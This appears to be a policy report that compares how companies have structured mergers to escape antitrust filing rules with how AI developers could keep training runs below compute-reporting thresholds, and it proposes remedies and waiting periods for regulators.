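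Acquisitions of small drug developers usually require filing only above the higher threshold, originally $200 million and now $535.5 million, because the developers have too few sales and assets to meet the size test for mid-sized deals. Cunningham and colleagues examined deals within 5% of this threshold and found that they clustered just below it only when the buyer and target had similar drugs. Buyers without a competing drug would also want to avoid the filing fee, so the likely motive was fear of an investigation.

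| Outcome by June 2017 | Drugs bought just below the threshold | Drugs bought just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Still in development | 3.6% | 7.6% |

To check whether slightly more expensive drugs are simply more likely to succeed, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison around an invented threshold, set at $150 million in 2000 and adjusted in the same way as the real one. They found no significant difference there. The bands are narrow, so a few drugs could change the percentages noticeably, but both the bunching and the outcomes suggest that companies steered their most harmful purchases away from review.

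### Splitting one purchase in two

In October 1991 Sara Lee, which owned Kiwi shoe polish, bought the shoe-care business of the British company Reckitt & Colman for about $25.8 million. Sara Lee already sold about 90% of the shoe polish in American supermarkets and other mass-market stores, and Reckitt's Griffin brand was one of its few remaining competitors.

The filing threshold was then $15 million, and certain foreign assets did not count toward it. Sara Lee signed one contract for the American assets at $13.1 million and another for the British assets at $12.7 million. But its negotiators had valued the American assets at $17.18 million and the British ones at $10.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* (1996). Splitting the final price in those proportions would have put the American share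 at about $16 million, enough to require a filing.

The evidence that Sara Lee meant to avoid filing was unusually good. Sara Lee had made offers only for the whole business, always on condition that the American part cost less than $15 million. The complaint also alleged that Sara Lee's negotiators wanted to avoid a filing because they feared the government would challenge the deal.

The FTC began investigating within four weeks of the purchase but did not obtain an order requiring Sara Lee to sell the Griffin brand until August 1994. Sara Lee filed its merger report that month, almost three years late. At $10,000 a day, the maximum penalty was about $12 million. Sara Lee settled for $3.1 million, which the Department of Justice's *Sara Lee Will Pay Record $3.1 Million Civil Penalty* (1996) describes as the largest penalty any company had paid for breaking the filing rules.

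### Parking the target with a temporary owner

A buyer that cannot wait for clearance may pay for a company immediately and have someone else hold it until the review ends. Canon did this when it bought Toshiba Medical Systems in 2016.

Toshiba had admitted in 2015 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its accounts, it needed the money from the sale before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016. By early March there was too little time for merger reviews in the United States and elsewhere. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) sets out what the companies did instead:

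1. They had their law firms arrange a new company, MS Holding, to hold the business temporarily.
2. Toshiba divided the ownership of the business into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and a set of options to acquire ordinary shares later.
3. On March 17, MS Holding paid about $900 for the voting shares. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options, and could not get the money back even if an authority blocked the deal.
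4. In December, after the authorities had cleared the deal, Canon used its options at a total cost of about $1. The business then bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price.

MS Holding formally controlled a $6.1 billion company for nine months, but it could not gain or lose anything meaningful from the company's performance. The Justice Department therefore argued that Canon had become the real owner in March.

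The authorities cleared the merger, but the companies still had to pay penalties for how they had carried it out. In June 2019, each agreed to pay $2.5 million in the United States, where the government had sought at least $6.36 million from each, and the European Commission fined Canon €28 million. Announcing the US settlement, the FTC (2019) explained that deliberately avoiding or delaying a filing undermines the system even if the companies have no anticompetitive motive.

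Canon appealed in Europe, arguing that it had not controlled the business until December. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in May 2022 (*The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon*, 2022). The judges asked whether Canon's steps in March had contributed, even in part, to the change of control. They found that they had, because from then on only Canon could decide who would finally own the business.

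The American penalties came to less than 0.1% of the price, and the European fine to about 0.5%. FTC staff later wrote that Toshiba had been trying to avoid bankruptcy. A company in that position might well have accepted fines of this size to meet its deadline.

American officials had dealt with simpler versions of parking in the 1980s. Some investors wanted to build up shares in a public company without making a merger filing, which would have alerted the company. They had an investment bank buy the shares and agree to hand them over later. In April 1988 the government settled three such cases, including one against Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

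The FTC can also object before such a deal goes through. In a November 2025 letter, it warned the drug company Novo Nordisk about a plan to pay $6 billion for convertible stock in a smaller company, Metsera, before filing. The FTC compared the plan with Canon's. Pfizer, which had already obtained clearance for its own offer, bought Metsera instead.

### Buying through a new partnership

For mid-sized deals, the American rules depend on the size of the buyer as well as the price. If a large company buys through a subsidiary, officials count the size of the whole group. But if nobody holds at least half of a partnership, officials treat it as a separate buyer.

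Suppose four investors each take a quarter of a new partnership, which then buys a chain of clinics for $300 million. The partnership has no sales and no regular balance sheet, so it is too small to meet the size test for filing and doesn't have to file. An established company making the same purchase might have to.

Asil, Barrios and Wollmann (2023), in *Misaligned Measures of Control*, argue that deals are often arranged to avoid filing in private equity, where firms use investors' money to buy companies and later sell them. These firms usually place several layers of specially created companies and partnerships between their investors and the business they buy. The layers reduce taxes, spread risk and distribute fees. Asil and colleagues use merger and filing data to argue that the layers can also exempt a purchase that would otherwise need a filing.

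The gap has become more important as private equity has grown. *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that private equity acquisitions increased tenfold over two decades and that firms increasingly used them to combine companies in the same industry. The gap closes for deals above $535.5 million, where the size test no longer applies.

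The government has punished a company for using a temporary partnership in this way. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, just below the $15 million threshold. It then formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more. No partner held half of the partnership, so nobody filed. Beazer did file before making an open offer for the rest of Koppers, and later bought out its partners on terms they had agreed in advance. In 1992 it paid $760,000 to settle the case.

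A private equity fund that keeps its structure for years, and saves tax by doing so, is much harder to challenge because officials would have to distinguish the wish to avoid filing from several ordinary reasons for the same structure.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In an acquihire, one company licenses another's technology and hires its key staff instead of buying the company. Large technology companies have made several such deals with AI startups.

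In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the leading staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and took a license to its technology. Although Inflection continued to exist, the European Commission concluded that the hires and the license together amounted to a lasting change of control, which is the EU's test for a merger, as WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control* explains.

The Commission still had no power to review the deal, because Inflection's sales were below the thresholds of the EU and its member states. Germany also has a threshold based on price, but it did not apply because Pi had too few users there. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the Grail ruling.

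Other authorities were able to review the deal under their own laws. The United Kingdom examined its effect on competition and cleared it. Brazil's authority can review some deals below its thresholds, and it ordered a review because the deal was similar in economic substance to an ordinary acquisition. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, found that these cases were exceptions. Authorities in four jurisdictions had examined eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies, and nearly all fell outside merger law.

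### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Groq designs chips for running finished models and says its chips use less energy for that work. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

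Either figure is more than a hundred times the American filing threshold, but the companies did not file. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use the technology and license it to others. The FTC office that runs the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset either. A deal that includes no purchase of shares or assets does not require a filing, whatever its price.

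These deals escaped the European and American filing rules for opposite reasons. The Commission regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to require a filing. Nvidia's deal was well above the American size threshold, but American rules did not count it as a purchase.

On January 16, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would investigate acquihires by large technology companies. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) welcomed the plan in a February letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. They urged the agencies not to let companies escape normal merger review, and listed Nvidia's deal with Groq and five similar deals.

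In March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asking whether the company had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They argued that the license would lose value for other companies because the engineers who could keep improving the technology had gone to Nvidia.

Reuters, citing The New York Times, reported in September that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into Nvidia soon after the deal was announced and had sent the company a formal request for information. Nvidia responded that the deal showed the American system working as it should. The FTC's inquiry had not led to a public case against Nvidia by September.

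Even a successful case might change little. The department could seek fines but probably would not try to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The current maximum fine is $53,088 a day, so a year-long violation would cost Nvidia up to about $19.4 million, roughly 0.1% of the deal's price. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild, and Nvidia has made a similar deal with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 of Poolside's staff.

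### The American anti-avoidance rule

Under section 801.90 of the HSR rules, officials must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file, and apply the filing requirements to "the substance of the transaction."

The government therefore has to show both that the companies chose the arrangement to avoid filing and that the deal would have needed a filing without it. In HSF Kramer's view, a company that deliberately agrees on a price of $133 million to stay below the threshold is safe if that is all it pays. The deal is worth $133 million whatever the company's motive. Sara Lee's case was different because the price in its American contract was lower than the value of the assets.

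To judge whether companies structured a deal to avoid filing, FTC staff ask whether they would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. A broader business reason does not excuse the structure if the benefit came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a good reason to want its money by March 31, but it could get the money by then only by skipping the wait. If a structure saves tax for reasons unrelated to filing and also happens to make a filing unnecessary, the staff do not regard it as avoidance.

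This test is difficult to apply because officials have to work out what the companies would have done if the law had been different. Most deal structures also have more than one purpose, and careful executives don't put in writing that they want to avoid filing. Investigators will rarely find evidence as clear as in the Canon case, where the companies had admitted that merger reviews would have kept them from completing an ordinary purchase before the deadline.

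The main cases in which the government has relied on the rule are few and far apart.

| Settlement | Device | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, three investors | An investment bank held shares for the buyer | $750,000 in Trump's case |
| 1992, Beazer | A partnership that nobody controlled | $760,000 |
| 1996, Sara Lee | Two contracts with an artificial division of the price | $3.1 million |
| 2019, Canon and Toshiba | A temporary owner | $2.5 million each |

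In Sara Lee's case, the government used the rule only as a fallback. It mainly argued that the company had failed to value the assets in good faith, which would have broken the filing rules whatever the company's purpose. The companies settled in all of these cases, so the courts did not have to decide how far the rule extends.

### The companies' reply

HSF Kramer argues that companies have no duty to choose a structure that requires a filing. The firm cites Judge Learned Hand's remark, in a tax case, that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. Hand ruled against the taxpayer in that case because the arrangement had no economic substance, and HSF Kramer accepts a similar limit for mergers.

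HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on mergers, compares acquihires with the cases the government has won. Those cases typically involved a middleman with no real stake in the business, a buyer that paid in full before filing, or an ownership structure that changed again after the review. Nvidia's deal with Groq has none of these features. Groq still operates and can sell the same license to someone else. The firm's work gives it an interest in a narrow rule, but its account of the earlier cases is fair.

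The argument is weaker about the deal's purpose than about its substance. A company might prefer an acquihire for reasons unrelated to filing, such as not wanting the startup's debts or its other businesses. But it might also want the engineers to start work within days rather than after a long investigation. FTC staff could treat that speed as a benefit of avoiding the filing, as they did with Toshiba's deadline.

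Officials would still have to show that the license and the hiring together amounted to a purchase. Their best evidence would probably be what happened to Groq after the deal. HSF Kramer concedes that a license might be exclusive in practice, whatever the contract calls it, if the licensor dissolves soon afterward. Officials will find that argument hard to make if Groq recovers as an independent competitor.

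The FTC could avoid having to prove why companies structured a deal as they did by changing what counts as an acquisition. In 2013, it amended its rules for the drug industry to require filings for some patent licenses that companies had not previously had to report. A similar amendment could cover any large license that comes with the hiring of a company's leaders. Companies would then have to report such a deal regardless of their reasons for it, and officials could examine it before the staff moved.

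## How could a developer arrange a training run to avoid reporting?

A developer could keep a run below a compute threshold by building on existing models, by improving the model in ways the law doesn't count, or by dividing the work among companies. The largest gap is distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's output. Neither the main American texts nor the European Commission's guidelines count the compute that trained the older model. Most of these methods are also ordinary engineering, so officials could rarely prove that a developer chose one to avoid reporting. A broad definition of what counts toward the threshold, plus a brief notice for runs somewhat below it, would work better than a rule based on the developer's motive.

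### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a model in a base run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Much of the training data comes from an older "teacher" model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| What counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Base run | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Base run and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Base run, reinforcement learning and teacher | 17 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

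Every row describes the same model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, says there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates usually cover only the first row. California's SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the Commission's guidelines all use a measure close to the second row. This model would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ on any count, but the same problem arises in the EU for models a tenth of the size.

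### What the texts count

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts compute from the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses nearly identical wording. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the broader principle that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then list exceptions.

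| Compute used for | FRONTIER Act and SB 53 | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Base run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating artificial training data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is public |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Unclear | Counts |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not mentioned | Does not count |
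| Running the finished model for users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Commission's exception for public data creates a small loophole. A developer could publish the data its models had generated and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, though competitors could also use the data.

### Adding compute later

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) first describes a developer whose model is just below the threshold. Instead of training a bigger model from scratch, the developer continues training the old one and calls the extra work fine-tuning. Each stage is below the threshold, although the two together exceed it. Sara Lee did something similar when it bought one shoe-care business under two contracts.

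Labeling part of a training run as fine-tuning need not make the model much less capable, because more training on general data improves a model whatever the developer calls it. President Biden's 2023 executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have counted it only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act largely prevent this form of avoidance by adding the compute used in later training to the original run's total.

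Pistillo and Villalobos preferred a narrower rule. Almost every developer fine-tunes its models, usually with less than 1% of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models in late 2024. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning only above 15% of the original training compute. They derived that figure from a study of how a language model's prediction error falls as compute grows. The error varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so it has to fall by about 2% before one can be confident of a real improvement. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the necessary increase in compute is

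(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up. The rule would exempt some models that ought to count. A developer could train a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, add 10% in fine-tuning and reach 1.045 × 10²⁶ without reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite evidence that some kinds of fine-tuning greatly improve a model with 1% of the original compute or less. The simpler American rule is better for developers near the threshold, who have to track their compute anyway.

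Moving compute from the base run to reinforcement learning is more like an earn-out, since the final amount of compute may depend on early results. Developers have good reason to do this regardless of the law. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many methods applied after the base run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would.

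The American texts count reinforcement learning but do not specify which parts. Producing the model's many attempts at each task can take more compute than learning from them, and a developer might argue that only the learning is training. If two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute in the example went into producing attempts, excluding it would reduce the total from 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines make this argument harder, because a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

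### Learning from a teacher

Distillation resembles Nvidia's deal with Groq, in which Nvidia obtained Groq's technology and people without buying the company. The student model gains much of the teacher model's ability, but the compute used to train the teacher counts only toward the teacher's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability level by up to ten times. Some of their evidence concerns a model's size rather than its training compute. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from. A more direct comparison found that the best distilled models needed 60% less compute to match ordinary ones. At that rate, a distilled model with a base run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would match an ordinary one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which a developer would have to report. But the experiments used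 models far smaller than today's frontier models, and the reduction may differ at larger scales.

A student also tends to be limited by its teacher. A developer whose teacher is below the threshold can make another model of similar ability with little compute, but it needs something more to produce one that is clearly better. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique, kickstarting, that removes this limit. In one experiment, AI agents that first learned from several specialized teachers took about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then outperformed it by 42%. Those agents were not large language models, so the result shows only that a student can surpass its teachers.

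The developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it inside the company, and sell only a smaller student. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a model an "incognito" teacher. It is a serious problem for laws that apply at release, but a pre-training rule would cover it, so officials would already know about the most capable model in the family. They could still miss a student whose teacher belonged to another company. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from the output of OpenAI's models.

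The Commission counts the compute a teacher uses to write training data, but this is usually small. A teacher with 400 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a trillion tokens would take

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 1% of the 8 × 10²⁵ used to train the teacher in the example. The guidelines provide some safeguard against avoidance when the teacher is the developer's own model. They treat everything a provider develops from one large base run as a single model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. The Commission could therefore argue that a student of a model above 10²⁵ has the same legal status as its teacher.

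New York briefly had a rule aimed at distillation. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The legislature then amended the law to bring it closer to California's and dropped this provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026. Even the original law would not have covered the model in the example, because its teacher was trained with less than 10²⁶ operations and so was not a frontier model.

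Most developers that distill models want a model that is smaller and cheaper to run. They would usually give that reason in their planning documents, and it would usually be true.

### Reusing, merging and enlarging models

A developer can split training into runs that are each too small to report, then combine the work by averaging the weights of several trained models or by starting a large model from the weights of a small one. The dialysis chains grew in much the same way, through a series of purchases that each fell below the merger filing threshold.

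Enlarging a smaller model instead of training one from scratch saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the technique, according to studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. In one study, enlarged models did as well as models trained from scratch with about half the compute, and the small starting model took only 1% of the total. A developer might well enlarge a model just to save money. Merging trained models takes little compute, but merging two models of 6 × 10²⁵ does not produce the equivalent of one model of 1.2 × 10²⁶, because much of what they have learned is the same.

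The Commission requires developers to add up the compute used to produce all the weights they combine or start from. The FRONTIER Act is much less clear. It counts a "substantial modification" of an earlier model but defines that phrase as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. A merger of two models that are both below the threshold doesn't fit that definition. The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write more detailed criteria within 180 days, and those could settle the question.

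If the earlier model belongs to another company, lawmakers have to decide who should report. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. The result, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model under SB 53. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute on the model. Under a literal reading, neither company qualifies. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a company has trained a frontier model, and it could cover the second company because the original run counts toward the model's total.

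Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this high threshold should leave most fine-tuning outside the rules.

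The one-third rule also leaves a gap just above the EU threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. The first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company has added only 31% of the original compute, so neither would normally have to notify the Commission. If the Commission learned of the model, it could still classify it as a systemic risk on its own initiative. A company can't use this gap by paying a contractor to do the extra training, because the guidelines treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

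### Using more compute after training

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each request, for example by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. None of these thresholds counts this compute, which is called inference compute. In a merger, the price similarly excludes a founder's salary for future work.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. Each answer then costs the developer more, which makes the method unattractive for a mass-market chatbot. It could still make sense for a research system or a cyberattack, where one good answer may be worth a great deal. Developers already build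 reasoning models that work this way, starting with OpenAI's o1, because customers will pay for better answers.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the training total. By their figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it ran with 1,000 times the normal inference compute. This rule would be hard to apply before training, when the developer may not know how customers will use the model. The conversion rate also depends on the task, so the same model could be above the threshold for coding and below it for translation. Officials would do better to ask about expected inference in the report than to use it to decide who must file.

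### Dividing the work

Using several data centers does not help a developer avoid the threshold, because the laws count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are. Dividing the stages of training among companies could help. SB 53 would not clearly cover either company in the published-model example, even if both were subsidiaries of the same group. The law includes affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention them. Dividing training this way does not make the model less capable and has little engineering purpose, which makes it the closest match to the partnerships that buyers have used to avoid merger filings.

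The FRONTIER Act also adds affiliates together only for revenue and spending. It defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would leave out a subsidiary that its parent owned directly. This is probably a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct. SB 53 uses similar words but makes clear that direct control counts too. Neither definition explains how large a stake amounts to control, so if four investors each owned a quarter of a new developer, its revenue and spending might not be added to any of theirs. The Commission's guidelines handle joint projects better, since they usually treat the coordinator of a consortium, or the consortium itself, as the provider.

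A developer could also train abroad. Engineers can use distant chips over the internet, so a duty that depended on where the data center is would be easy to escape. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. EU law covers foreign developers once their models reach the European market. If a developer clearly excludes Europe but another company brings the model there in its own product, that company becomes responsible. These rules make it hard to sell a model while avoiding the law, but they do less about a model that a company trains abroad and uses only there.

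### Estimating low

The simplest method is to forecast total compute just below the reporting threshold and then exceed the threshold. Merging companies have similar freedom when the price is uncertain, because the buyer's board estimates its value in good faith. A low forecast doesn't make the model less capable. Honest developers will also exceed their forecasts, because they extend runs that are going well.

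The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. At the American threshold, the same allowance would let a developer forecast 8 × 10²⁵ and finish at 1.04 × 10²⁶, and the estimate would still be acceptable. The Commission limits this problem by telling providers in its guidelines to record their assumptions, monitor their compute and notify it once they know that a model will exceed the threshold.

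The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and, unlike SB 53, does not mention the compute a developer intends to use. A developer halfway through a planned run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could argue that it had not yet trained, or even started to train, a frontier model. The bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that Congress would want to include this developer. Adding SB 53's wording on intended compute would remove the doubt.

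### Have developers already adjusted?

Public data cannot show whether developers are keeping training runs just below 10²⁶ operations. Researchers could detect bunching among mergers because they had thousands of deals with known prices. The average error in Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores could make a run of 9 × 10²⁵ appear anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Errors of that size would hide real bunching below 10²⁶, and an apparent cluster could be an accident. Governments do not have independent figures either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no technical means of checking the compute that developers reported.

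Pistillo and Villalobos identify ways developers could avoid reporting, but their examples come mostly from researchers trying to make models cheaper. Developers have had little reason to avoid the rules so far, because the rules are new and cannot delay a training run.

Developers with the largest runs would struggle to avoid reporting. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which also has Pistillo as first author, argues that they cannot easily reduce compute without making their models worse. A developer that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and saved 60% through distillation would still use 2 × 10²⁶, twice the American threshold. Its run would fall below the threshold only if the tenfold saving were realistic. Avoidance is therefore most likely among developers whose runs would otherwise be slightly above the threshold.

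### Which remedies would work?

Australia's merger law adds up a buyer's purchases over three years. Shared weights are a better reason than shared timing to add training runs together. If a developer trains two separate models in the same month, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each, neither model gains from the other's run, while a run that continues training a two-year-old model benefits from all the earlier work. The law should count all the compute behind the weights a developer starts from, as the Commission's guidelines do, regardless of when that training happened or which company did it.

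Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, needs a separate rule. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first option would require reports on tiny models made for phones, unless it came with a minimum cost like New York's $5 million. The second would cover the model in the example, but also runs of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations that got very little help from a teacher. A simpler rule would add the teacher's compute to the student's when the same corporate group trained both models and the student's own training exceeded 10²⁵. The developer in the example would then have to report a total of 17 × 10²⁵. This rule would not cover students of other companies' models, because a student's developer usually cannot find out how much compute went into training another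 company's teacher.

The easiest improvement is to count a developer and its affiliates together. Lawmakers could add the words "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act now omit them there. They would also need a test of control that covers joint ventures.

A general anti-avoidance rule like section 801.90 would be useful mainly as a fallback. A developer that distilled a model or used more reinforcement learning could nearly always show that it would have done so without a duty to report. A group that passed a half-trained model from one subsidiary to another would have more trouble showing this. The rule would deter artificial arrangements like that one, but officials should not rely on it to correct a definition that leaves out important compute.

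A duty to update the forecast would cover runs that use more compute than planned, and the Commission's guidelines already contain one. The duty should begin when managers approve the extra compute, because that decision leaves a dated record. If it began only when the total passed the threshold, officials would learn of the change after the developer had completed most of the run.

The last remedy is a reporting margin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a "safety buffer", a lower threshold that allows for improvements after the base run. The size of the margin depends on what it is meant to cover:

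- For estimates that are 30% too low, the threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to about 7.7 × 10²⁵.
- For reinforcement learning that adds half as much compute again as the base run, it would fall to about 6.7 × 10²⁵.
- For a 60% saving from distillation, it would fall to 4 × 10²⁵.

Any lower threshold gives developers a new figure to stay below. They would have less reason to stay below it if runs inside the margin required only a one-page notice listing the planned compute, the models the run builds on and the companies involved. With a margin starting at 5 × 10²⁵, the developer in the example would have to send that notice for its base run alone, and officials could then ask about the teacher model. The notices would also show how many developers were planning runs just below 10²⁶, giving officials evidence of bunching that public data cannot provide.

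## How long should a developer wait, and what could a regulator do in that time?

A wait of about 30 days before a large training run would give officials time to check the developer's plans and security. It would delay the developer very little if the developer reported the run while still preparing its computers. But officials could not learn in that time what the model will be able to do, so they would also need reviews during the run. In merger control, a 30-day wait can turn into ten months, so an AI law should limit how far officials can extend the wait.

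### From filing to closing in the United States

American officials can't spend all of the first 30 days investigating a merger, because the FTC and the Justice Department must first agree on which of them will do it. Collins notes that in extreme cases they argue until the last day. The staff usually call the companies seven to ten days after the filing to ask for recent business plans and a list of the largest customers. They spend most of the remaining time interviewing those customers.

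If the staff see no serious problem but haven't finished their interviews, they may suggest that the buyer withdraw its filing and refile within two business days. Refiling starts a new 30-day period without a second fee. The companies cannot agree to a longer period, because the statute fixes its length.

If the staff are still worried, the agency issues a second request. It can send each company only one, so, as Collins puts it, "If you can only ask once, ask for everything." A request often covers the files of 60 to 120 employees, and companies typically take 8 to 30 weeks to respond. The final 30-day waiting period begins only when both companies have complied.

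Even then the agency often needs more time, so it asks for a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close the deal, typically for another 60 days. Companies usually sign because the agency will sue if it runs out of time. The table shows how long these steps could take in total for one deal.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both companies file |
| 29 | The buyer withdraws its filing |
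| 31 | The buyer refiles, starting a new 30-day period |
| 60 | The agency issues a second request |
| 200 | Both companies finish complying, after 20 weeks |
| 230 | The statutory waiting period ends |
| 290 | The timing agreement ends |

Congress did not intend merging companies to wait long. It dropped a provision for automatic delays from the 1976 bill because waits of many months might kill most mergers. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the bill's sponsors, said that lengthy delays and extended searches should be rare.

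The companies and the agency can also disagree about whether the last 30 days have begun. In 2005 the video rental chain Blockbuster answered a second request with the equivalent of more than 1,900 boxes of documents, which its outside lawyers had spent almost 16,000 hours preparing. The FTC said the answer was incomplete, so the 30 days had not started. Blockbuster, which Collins represented, said they had. The FTC went to court, but the two sides agreed on an end date within days, so no judge decided who was right.

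### The European timetable

The European Commission has 25 working days for a first review, known as Phase I, or 35 if the companies offer concessions. If it still has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts 90 working days and can run to 125 with extensions. Together the two phases can take up to 160 working days, or a little over seven months, and longer if the Commission pauses the deadline because the companies are slow to supply information.

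These limits do not cover the informal talks that come first, in which companies show officials drafts of their notification and answer questions. The limits start to run only when the companies formally file a complete version. *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), the law firm Dechert's regular survey of merger reviews, describes two cases that ended in the second quarter of 2026. The companies notified the Commission about five months after signing, and the Commission then finished both reviews within the standard 35 working days. The cases took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision.

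Harder cases take much longer. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) put the average Phase II investigation at 17.9 months. The seven investigations then pending had averaged more than 10 months between announcement and filing, longer than the whole statutory timetable.

### How long companies really wait

Most American merger reviews end at the first stage. In fiscal year 2025, the agencies issued second requests in 2.1% of the deals where they could have, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). Nearly all the others could close within 30 days, or about 60 if the buyer refiled.

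Serious merger investigations in the United States averaged 7.1 months in 2011 and 2012, 11.3 months under President Biden and 12.3 months in 2025. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) calls the 2025 figure the highest in about 30 years. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, though only nine investigations ended in that time. Dechert compiled most of these figures. It counts from the announcement of the deal, so its averages include the time companies spent preparing to file. They leave out investigations that the agencies closed without a public statement.

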